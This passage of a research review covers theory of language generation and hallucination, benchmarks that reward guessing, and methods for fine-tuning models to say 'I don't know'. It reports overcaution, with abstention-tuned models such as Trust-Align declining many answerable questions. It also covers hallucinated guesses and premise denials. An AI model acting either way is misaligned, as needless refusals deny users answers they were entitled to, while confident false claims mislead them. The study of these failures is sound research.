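3. Output an unseen string from the last candidate kept.

If an earlier candidate doesn't contain all of K, the adversary must eventually show a string that eliminates it. Once all such candidates are gone, K always passes the second step. Any candidate kept after K lies inside K, so the learner can safely use it without knowing which candidate is K. A simpler learner that always used the first candidate to fit the examples could fail. If "all integers" came first on the list, no example would ever rule it out, and the learner could produce invalid negative numbers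 forever.

The drawback is that the last candidate kept may be a smaller and smaller part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every successful learner has to give up variety this way.

### Why full breadth is often impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered that for most collections it does. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string of K a nonzero probability. They judge a trained generator by its range, the set of strings it can output. The generator is valid, or "consistent" in their terms, if its range contains only unseen strings of K, and it has breadth if its range contains all of them. The probability of meeting each requirement must approach 1 as the number of examples grows.

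They prove that no algorithm can meet both requirements for a collection if it is impossible to name the true language in it. The proof assumes that a computer can decide whether the generator can produce a given string. This assumption holds for any system that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as language models do.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose K is "from −5 upward". Valid examples can never rule out the candidate "all integers". But the range of a generator with both properties would include −5 and exclude −6, so checking the range would identify the true candidate. This would make it possible to name the language, which Gold and Angluin showed to be impossible.

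Angluin's condition for naming a language is, roughly, that every candidate has a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller candidate fully contains. For "from −5 upward", −5 alone is a telltale set. "All integers" has none, because any finite set of integers also fits some smaller candidate "from −n upward". Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and breadth are compatible for collections that meet the condition, with a probability of failure that falls almost exponentially. For other collections, the two remain incompatible even when the generator may miss finitely many strings, if its range must eventually stop changing.

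Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that no generator, however it works, can succeed on the collection of integer sets. Their requirement for success is also weaker: if the examples stop, the learner must be able to cover the rest of K by itself, but it may make finitely many errors, and strings it has already seen or produced count as covered.

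The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if K were the integers from 0 upward. A successful learner must reach a point where, if it continued on its own, it would output only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and starts again from 0, as if K were the integers from −1 upward, and waits until the learner would output only finitely many numbers below −1. It continues with −2, −3 and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all integers, but the learner repeatedly reaches a point where it would leave out infinitely many of them.

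For other collections, allowing a single error avoids the problem. Suppose that K is either all integers or all integers except one. A learner that ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on makes at most one error and misses nothing. This satisfies Charikar and Pabbaraju's requirement, although no learner can achieve breadth on this collection in the stricter sense of Kalavasis and colleagues. Similarly, Sayedi and colleagues found that allowing one mistake in labeling greatly reduced the number of abstentions.

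The loss of variety also looks smaller when one counts everything a learner outputs as examples keep coming. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured breadth this way, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and measured the share of the first k strings that the learner outputs at some point, as k grows. For every countable collection, they found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of K. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can use up the other half as examples.

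In the integer example, the learner can add a lot of variety by taking a small risk. Whenever a new lowest number appears, it could try the number just below it once. If K is "from −5 upward", this fails only after −5 has appeared, so the learner makes at most one error this way. If K is the set of all integers, every attempt succeeds.

### Learning from invalid examples

The impossibility results assume that the learner sees only valid strings. Gold showed that naming the language becomes possible for every countable collection if the learner also sees invalid strings, labeled as such. The learner keeps the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate disagrees with K about some string, and is eliminated once the learner sees that string's label. For example, if K is "from −5 upward", the learner can rule out "all integers" when it sees −6 labeled invalid, which no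 valid example would allow. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that, with such labels, validity and full breadth are compatible for every countable collection. They regard this as a theoretical reason to give language models human feedback after their initial training, since people can mark outputs as wrong.

The theorem shows that invalid examples supply the missing information, but it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will use that information correctly. The learner in the theorem uses an invalid example only to eliminate candidates that contain it. When a neural network trains on such an example, its responses to similar inputs, including valid ones, also change. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding that training image classifiers on outliers often made them worse at recognizing noisy pictures.

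### Errors that never stop

Real language models don't stop making errors after some finite time. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore allow a learner to err forever and study β, the share of its outputs that is wrong in the long run. For every β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is β. For other collections, a learner must make infinitely many errors, but their share of its outputs approaches zero. In one collection, the adversary can keep any learner from ever producing a valid string.

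They prove a similar result for errors and breadth together, measuring breadth as Kleinberg and Wei did. For every β above 0 and every α from 0 to 1/2, there is a collection whose lowest possible error rate is β and whose greatest possible breadth is α. A learner could lower its error rate by repeating a few safe strings, so they also prove the result for learners that are not allowed to repeat strings.

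This hierarchy ranks collections by difficulty. For each of these collections, one algorithm achieves both the lowest error rate and the greatest breadth, so there is no trade-off between the two.

The collections in the hierarchy are also uncountable, meaning that they contain too many languages to fit on a numbered list. All the languages that grammars or computer programs can define are countable, and for them a learner needs to make only finitely many errors. The hierarchy is therefore a poor explanation for the errors of practical models.

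### How much this says about real text

The theorems on full breadth apply to countable collections, even very simple ones. Their relevance to natural text depends on whether the possible "languages" of true statements are nested in the same way as the integer sets. The proofs don't show whether they are, because one bad case, or one bad order of examples, is enough to prove that no method always works.

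Kalavasis and colleagues also define validity very strictly. A generator is invalid if it could ever output an error, however rarely. A language model that samples from a full softmax gives every possible string some probability, so it would count as invalid even if it erred only once in a trillion outputs.

Users need correct answers to particular questions more than they need a model that can produce every valid string, and a model answering a question can't limit itself to strings it is sure are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two languages made from the letters a and b. Both contain every string that begins with a. One also contains the strings of odd length that begin with b, and the other contains those of even length. After a million examples that begin with a, a learner that must continue a string beginning with b can only guess whether to make its length odd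 or even. An example beginning with b must eventually appear and show which language is the right one. Until then, a learner that could abstain would do so, because the two languages differ on which strings beginning with b are valid.

### Facts that appear only once

According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a model whose probabilities match its training text must sometimes hallucinate, or present a false statement as true. Their result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, on which the model's error rate should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

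The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts the data leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone removes one statement at random from the data. The rest of the data lacks that fact only if it appeared once. So if 20% of the statements give facts that appear only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the source will give dates for these people too, and nearly all will be wrong, because other people's birthdays don't help predict them.

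*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives this result from a more general one. To generate valid statements, a model must in effect judge which statements are valid, so difficulty in judging leads to errors in generating. The paper sets a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn with the same frequencies as in the training text, and half are random plausible errors. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

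generation error rate ≥ 2 · (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ concerns the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between their total share of the model's output and their total share of the training text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately:

- An error that the model judges valid has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in its output, but makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.
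- Suppose the model judges some valid statements to be errors. If δ is small, its low-probability statements have about the same total share of its output as of real text. But valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

The bound can be very tight, as the example of one person's birthday shows. Suppose a model has no information about the birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold, so the model classifies every date as wrong. This is a mistake only for the true date, which makes up half of the test. No date's probability exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate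 is 364/365, also 99.7%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, give an exact form of the result for arbitrary facts. With N training examples, of which a share s are single appearances, and at least m wrong answers to each question, the following holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

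For birthdays with s = 20% and δ = 0, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. The 20% figure is therefore the limit for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with δ = 0 whose error rate exceeds s by at most 13/√N, so the figure is nearly exact for datasets of that size.

The theorem doesn't predict many errors about national capitals, which appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But most publications also appear more than once, so the theorem doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model is a poor fit for the task. An extreme case is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and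 was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't distinguish the sentence that should end with "her mind" from the one that should end with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

### How abstaining avoids the bound

The theorems allow for language models that never hallucinate, such as one that always answers "I don't know", because the bound on errors falls as the term δ rises. Suppose a model learns the birthdays in its training data perfectly and says "I don't know" about everyone else. It then abstains on about 20% of the questions that the text it imitates would have answered, which raises δ to about 20% and lowers the bound to zero.

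Kalai and colleagues therefore say that a well-aligned model should be "poorly calibrated". They call a model calibrated when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which is different from its confidence matching its chance of being right. The quantity δ measures one kind of mismatch with the text. A model can depart from the text's frequencies by abstaining more often and still rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

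Initial training works against such a departure. It rewards the model for giving high probability to real text, and whenever δ is above zero, the model could do better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because what the writers don't know differs from what the model doesn't know. An obituary writer knows the date of birth, even if the model will never see it anywhere else.

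A model that abstains on arbitrary facts loses almost no right answers. If it declines to guess 365 unknown birthdays, it gives up one right answer on average and avoids 364 errors. Better extrapolation wouldn't help, because there is no pattern to extend. Where there is a pattern, as in spelling, a good model can tell valid text from errors, and the bound doesn't imply that it must make mistakes. The unavoidable errors in these theorems therefore occur where abstaining loses the fewest right answers. But the theorems don't show that a model can be trained to abstain in those cases without also abstaining on questions it could have worked out.

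Researchers disagree about how to describe these results. Charikar and Pabbaraju count their theorem among the evidence that language models with desirable properties "must necessarily hallucinate". In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI answers the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain. The positions differ because Charikar and Pabbaraju require the learner to cover a whole language and don't let it abstain, while OpenAI accepts leaving some questions unanswered.

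### Grading that rewards guessing

Models could avoid these errors by abstaining, but they still make them after developers train them further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who choose among models by test score will therefore favor the ones that guess.

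Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a response that doesn't help the user may receive 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a "fair" response that contains hallucinations may receive 5 or 6.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures are percentages of all questions:

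| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no special instruction | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, no special instruction | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to give its best guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to give its best guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

By ordinary accuracy, o4-mini is ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess serves as a forced-answer test, which shows that it has at least as much knowledge as o4-mini. By abstaining, GPT-5-mini had withheld about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether training GPT-5-mini to abstain affected its knowledge.

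An experiment with four larger models, run in February 2026, avoids this problem because it left the models unchanged. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The number of wrong answers follows from the published scores with and without a penalty for errors. These are approximate results per 100 questions:

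| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check withheld between 3 and 13 right answers and prevented between 10 and 32 errors. It lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, it raised all four scores.

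Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Under open rubrics, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. But at zero, the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining, so the gain of one or two points in accuracy shows the value of a second attempt.

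The same experiment suggests that better grading instructions aren't enough. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but they still overestimated their chances of being right and answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Right-or-wrong grading certainly favors guessing, but how much hallucination it causes is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions given to already trained models, but they didn't train similar models under different grading schemes and compare the results, which would test the claim directly. They also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model that responds well to a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes in everyday use.

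## Language models fine-tuned to say they do not know

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise be wrong, instead of relying on instructions. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a fairly small set of examples. The method reliably makes models decline more often, but they also decline many questions they could have answered.

### The standard recipe

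Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. Some of the examples ask for facts that the model never learned in its initial training, and it has to produce an answer anyway. Their remedy sorts the examples by what the model can already answer. The version that later papers treat as standard has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set that comes with reference answers.
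2. Label a question "known" if the model gets it right and "unknown" if it gets it wrong. Some versions ask ten times and use the share of right answers.
3. Replace the reference answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

The main version of R-Tuning is milder because it keeps the right answer to every question and adds "I am sure" if the model knows the answer or "I am unsure" if it doesn't. The model therefore always gives an answer that researchers can grade, and they can use its stated certainty as a confidence score.

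Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share of right ones over all thresholds. The score rises when more answers are right and when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. They trained LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model, on half of the subjects in the MMLU exam and tested it on the other half. Average precision was 77.4%, compared with 67.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. On new subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it was 77.3%, compared with 64.1%. The benefit on new subjects was common, but the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 74.6% on ParaRel, compared with 78.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

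The tuned models also declined 87% to 99% of questions that rested on false premises or invented concepts, while the comparison models answered most of them. Those tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%.

### Why the models decline too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that the standard way of fine-tuning a model to say it does not know made it worse at ordinary questions. With abstentions counted as failures, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries. They propose two causes for the drop.

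Nearly identical questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model has only weakly learned the dates of several minor composers. If it happens to get one right and the next one wrong, the recipe labels the first question "known" and the second "unknown", although the network represents the two almost identically. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer one and decline the other, and it may learn to decline all such questions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, examples with "I don't know" outnumbered the others by four to one, which probably strengthened this tendency.

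The second cause is that fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer, but the labels describe the model as it was before. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on questions that it already answered well. On MMLU, the probability of the right choice rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%. The standard recipe would still train the model to decline them. The effect was weaker on TriviaQA, where 12% to 23% of such questions improved, and an improvement doesn't always make the answer right.

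Their own method, CRaFT, discards unknown questions that improve during this trial run. From the rest it keeps the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that it answers least consistently. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, in percent of all questions:

| Training | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
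| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| None, but told that it may decline | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 |
| Standard recipe | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, with no "I don't know" in the examples, reduced correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. The model left 6.9% of the questions unanswered, but even if it had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would have been 61.9%, still 4.9 points lower than before. Fine-tuning itself may therefore cause part of the damage that people attribute to abstention training. MMLU shows no such loss, perhaps because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights for it, whereas they changed the whole network for TriviaQA.

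CRaFT is meant to reduce excessive refusal, but on both tests it gave fewer right answers than the standard recipe. It also gave fewer wrong answers, so whether it is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1 point per error, CRaFT scores 43.7 per 100 questions on MMLU, against 42.3 for the standard recipe and 33.7 for the untrained model. On TriviaQA, the untrained model answers every question and scores 33.6, slightly above the two trained versions at 32.6 and 32.2. With a penalty of 3 points, the untrained model's TriviaQA score falls to −32.8, while CRaFT scores 10.8 and the standard recipe 5.8.

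### Discarding borderline questions and cutting answers short

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, April 2026) went further in removing ambiguous examples. Its method, GeoDe, reads the network's internal state just before the network begins to answer. An and colleagues trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe is a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between the states that precede right answers and those that precede wrong ones. The two kinds of state overlap near the boundary, in a region the paper calls the gray zone. A question may land on the wrong side because of a lucky guess, for example, or because the model knew the answer but formatted it badly.

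GeoDe then applies the probe to the remaining training questions and keeps only the 25% farthest from the boundary. It labels each question by the side it falls on and fine-tunes the model on them. A second version, which reads the model's state after it has answered, gives similar results.

An and colleagues report two scores. The answering score combines the share of originally right answers that the model still gives with the share of its answers that are right. The abstaining score combines the share of originally wrong answers that it now declines to give with the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, trained only on TriviaQA, the scores were:

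| Test | Answering, R-Tuning | Answering, GeoDe | Abstaining, R-Tuning | Abstaining, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Natural Questions | 47.0 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| SciQ (school science) | 69.9 | 81.9 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 18.4 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

"R-Tuning" here means the standard recipe with replaced answers. On the three unfamiliar tests, GeoDe mostly restored correct answers and changed the abstaining score little. With Qwen3-8B, another open-weight model, the gains were smaller, and the answering score on SciQ fell from 86.5 to 81.8. The scores don't distinguish withheld answers from lost ability, because a previously correct answer counts as missing whether the tuned model now declines the question or answers it incorrectly.

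Both of these methods treat an answer as a single unit, which suits trivia but not a biography or a proof. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) split a model's responses into single statements or reasoning steps and check whether each one is correct. They then build training examples that leave out the wrong parts or replace them with "Unsure from Here". A model trained this way can give the steps it can do reliably and stop before it would start to go wrong. A threshold set before training determines how cautious the examples are.

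Franzmeyer and colleagues tested HALT on biographies, mathematics, programming and medicine. On average, it raised the share of correct fragments by 15% over comparable methods, but raised a score that combines correctness with completeness by only 4%. Shorter answers therefore offset most of the gain in correctness. At the most cautious setting, the share of correct fragments from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 51% to 87%, and its answers were 53% as complete as those after ordinary fine-tuning.

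In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2.5% of the answers in an ordinary fine-tuning set as abstentions, and four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters then declined more unanswerable questions. The effect was much larger when they chose the examples by estimated influence on abstention rather than at random. They report that the changes stayed mostly within the intended behavior and did not degrade the models' other capabilities.

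### A test made from new Minecraft items

Such training is hard to test fairly because researchers rarely know what a model has learned. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses this with the video game Minecraft, which keeps getting new items and creatures. Models could search only the March 31, 2025 version of the game's wiki. The test has 700 answerable questions based on the 2,642 pages in that version, and 300 unanswerable ones based on 170 pages that editors created later.

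Each question begins with a short scene drawn from the old pages. In one, a player rides a horse toward a fence and asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is 4, but copper horse armor entered the wiki only in July 2025. The search finds pages on horses and on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which look relevant but don't contain the answer. Gemma 4 31B answered that the passages didn't cover copper armor. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 points without the search.

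Thakur and colleagues report three measures:

- The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model admits that it lacks the information.
- The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer.
- Answer accuracy is its average score on the answerable questions, with half a point for a partly right answer and nothing for an abstention.

The evaluation covered 27 models in 40 configurations, since 13 of the models can run with or without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. In the standard setting, the model receives the five passages that best match the question and may also use what it learned in training.

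### What abstention training did on this test

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Two come from Trust-Align, a 2025 method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses to answer only from the documents it receives. The third is Abstain-R1. All three started from versions of Qwen2.5, and these are the results in percent:

| Model | Correct abstention | Attempt rate | Answer accuracy |
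|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |

Trust-Align more than halved the accuracy of both models, and about nine tenths of the drop came from declining questions that the untuned base models could often answer. The 3B model declined 395 answerable questions on which its base had scored 43.2%, which accounts for about 24 of the 26 points it lost. The 7B model declined 401 questions on which its base had scored 52.4%, which accounts for 30 of the 33 points it lost.

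The remaining tenth suggests that the models lost some ability. On the questions that Trust-Align 3B answered, it scored 52%, and the published figures imply that its base model scored about 57% on the same questions. For the 7B model, the figures are 57% and 65%. The loss could be larger, because nobody made the tuned models answer the questions they had declined.

Trust-Align 3B was also only slightly better than chance at declining the questions its base model got wrong. The base model scored 43% on the declined questions, and would have scored about 49% if they had been chosen at random.

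Thakur and colleagues caution that Trust-Align learned a different rule, to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer, whereas their test also accepts answers from memory. But the search had found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model following that rule would decline only about 63 of the 700. Most of the 395 refusals must have another cause, such as an unfamiliar prompt or a kind of text absent from the model's abstention training. If so, the model's ability to tell when to abstain failed to carry over to new material.

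A strict instruction can produce the same result without any training. When Thakur and colleagues told ordinary models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, the models declined 93% to 99% of a sample of unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When allowed to use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

### Abstain-R1 and the trade-off between models

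Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what is missing adds another 0.7. For example, if a problem requires computing x² + y but never defines y, the model should point that out. Because a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than an abstention, the rewards train the model to recognize defective questions but not to decline sound ones that it can't answer.

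On Liang and colleagues' own test, training raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 9.4% to 68.1%, and its accuracy on answerable ones from 48.8% to 57.2%. The same training without any unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Needless abstentions account for this difference, because the model that learned to abstain declined 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the other model. When it did answer, it was slightly more accurate, at 72% against 68%.

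Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined to answer 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

Some of Abstain-R1's caution on DeclineCraft comes from its prompt. With the same prompt, the untuned base model correctly abstained on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training raised the correct abstention rate by 12 percentage points and lowered the attempt rate by about 3.

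Thakur and colleagues plotted all the models by attempt rate and correct abstention rate and drew a frontier through the best untuned ones. Abstain-R1 lies on the frontier, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the same correct abstention rate and attempts 78.7% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align's correct abstention rate is slightly higher than any on the frontier, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error, and Trust-Align attempts far fewer questions than any untuned model. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves these models along the trade-off "rather than beyond it".

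This conclusion holds for the frontier, but the frontier joins different models, many of them much larger, and the untuned 3B model started well below it. Gemma 3 27B attempted 98.4% of answerable questions and correctly abstained on 71.3% of unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar attempt rate but correctly abstained half as often. A small model that rises to the frontier from below may therefore have improved on its own earlier trade-off curve. Testing this would require varying a confidence threshold on the untuned model and comparing the resulting curve with the tuned model's result.

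### When a good inference counts as a failure

A player could infer the answers to some of the 300 unanswerable questions. For instance, one question is whether Minecraft's new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. Thakur and colleagues kept such questions during their manual review. They argue that a model should abstain even though its guess may be right, because neither the old wiki nor the model's training establishes that the rule applies to copper.

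A model that answers "yes" is extrapolating a general rule to an item it has never seen, and its answer is right if the rule holds. DeclineCraft counts this answer as a failure to abstain, a standard similar to the one for learners that are never allowed to be wrong. Under Chow's rule, by contrast, if there is a 90% chance that copper follows iron, the model should answer when the threshold t is 0.75 and abstain when it is 0.95.

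The benchmark's data give an idea of how often inference succeeds. To check whether any model had seen the new pages, Thakur and colleagues posed the unanswerable questions without retrieval and graded the answers. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its knowledge ends in June 2024, before any of the pages existed. The researchers attribute its right answers to guesses based on older, general rules of the game. The GPT-5 models attempted only 57.5% of the questions and scored 26.7% on those, which suggests that they could partly tell which answers they could infer.

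For most of these questions, abstaining is the right decision at any ordinary threshold. The armor values for iron and gold, for example, don't determine the value for copper. But a minority of the answers scored as failures are successful extrapolations, and a model trained to do well on this test would learn to withhold them. The grading also labels each response only as an abstention, an attempted answer or a denial that the item exists. It has no category for a reply such as "iron tools accept it, so copper tools probably do", which would give the player both the inference and its uncertainty.

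### Retrieval, size and thinking

Giving models the wiki passages improved both sides of the trade-off. The average correct abstention rate over the 40 configurations rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the attempt rate rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. For example, passages that list four kinds of horse armor supply facts for other questions and make it easier to notice that copper is not on the list.

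Letting models request up to two further rounds of retrieval undid some of this, lowering the correct abstention rate to 46.4% with almost no change in accuracy. For example, when asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a new creature, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. After more searching, it found a page on Magma Cubes, decided that the two were the same creature, and listed three sizes. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered the average correct abstention rate, though by less.

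Larger models tended to answer more accurately but did not abstain more reliably. Among 20 open-weight models, the rank correlation between total size and answer accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Release date had no clear relationship with abstention either. Among models run without thinking, Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy, 77.2%, but abstained correctly on only 36.0% of unanswerable questions.

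The effect of thinking depended on retrieval. Without the wiki passages, thinking significantly lowered the correct abstention rate for 8 of the 13 models that can switch it on and off, and raised it for none. The average drop was 14 points. AbstentionBench, another set of tests, also shows less abstention after training for reasoning. With the passages, the average change was only −0.9 points, but the rate rose by 11.6 points on average in the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven.

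Many of the lost abstentions turned into what Thakur and colleagues call premise denial. Asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B with thinking replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, then gave the value for gold. The model had found no record of the item and answered as if it didn't exist, although the person asking might be playing a newer version. Without retrieval, thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions.

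How serious this is depends partly on the scoring. If premise denials count as abstentions, the benefit of retrieval remains, but the findings on thinking change. The prompt also lacked a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, and adding one might prevent some denials. There is still good reason to score denials as errors, because although a player who has just crafted the armor will ignore a denial, a software agent may pass it on without detecting the error.

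### The internal switch between answering and declining

If fine-tuning often makes a network refuse the wrong questions, the network might lack good information about what it can answer, or it might have that information and not use it. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have found evidence for the second explanation. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies that found circuits for recognizing familiar people and things, and traced some hallucinations to misfires in those circuits. They also look for the parts of the network that determine whether it answers or declines.

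Just before the model writes its first word, it has a logit for every possible next token. The margin is the highest logit among tokens that do not begin an abstention, minus the highest logit among tokens that do. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The study covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the networks contain considerable information about which questions are answerable. But the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

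To find the responsible parts, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which moves information between words, and to every MLP block, which processes it at each position. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure to close the gates and, separately, to open them. A part promotes answering if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and abstaining if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. The other gates move whichever way they are pushed. In the median model, only 5.2% of the parts had a definite role.

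The parts of the network that promote answering tend to come before those that promote abstention. Support for answering builds up over about the first 80% of the layers, both when the model correctly abstains and when it mistakenly answers. The parts that promote abstention then push against answering, but often too weakly to reverse the decision.

When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the parts of a model that promote abstention by up to three times, mistaken answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the parts that promote answering had the reverse effect, with 41.8% mistaken answers and 21.0% needless abstentions. The two error rates add up to between 61% and 63% in all three cases, so each intervention exchanged one kind of error for the other almost one for one. The resemblance to Trust-Align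 suggests that a similar mechanism may be at work there, but nobody has examined that model's circuit.

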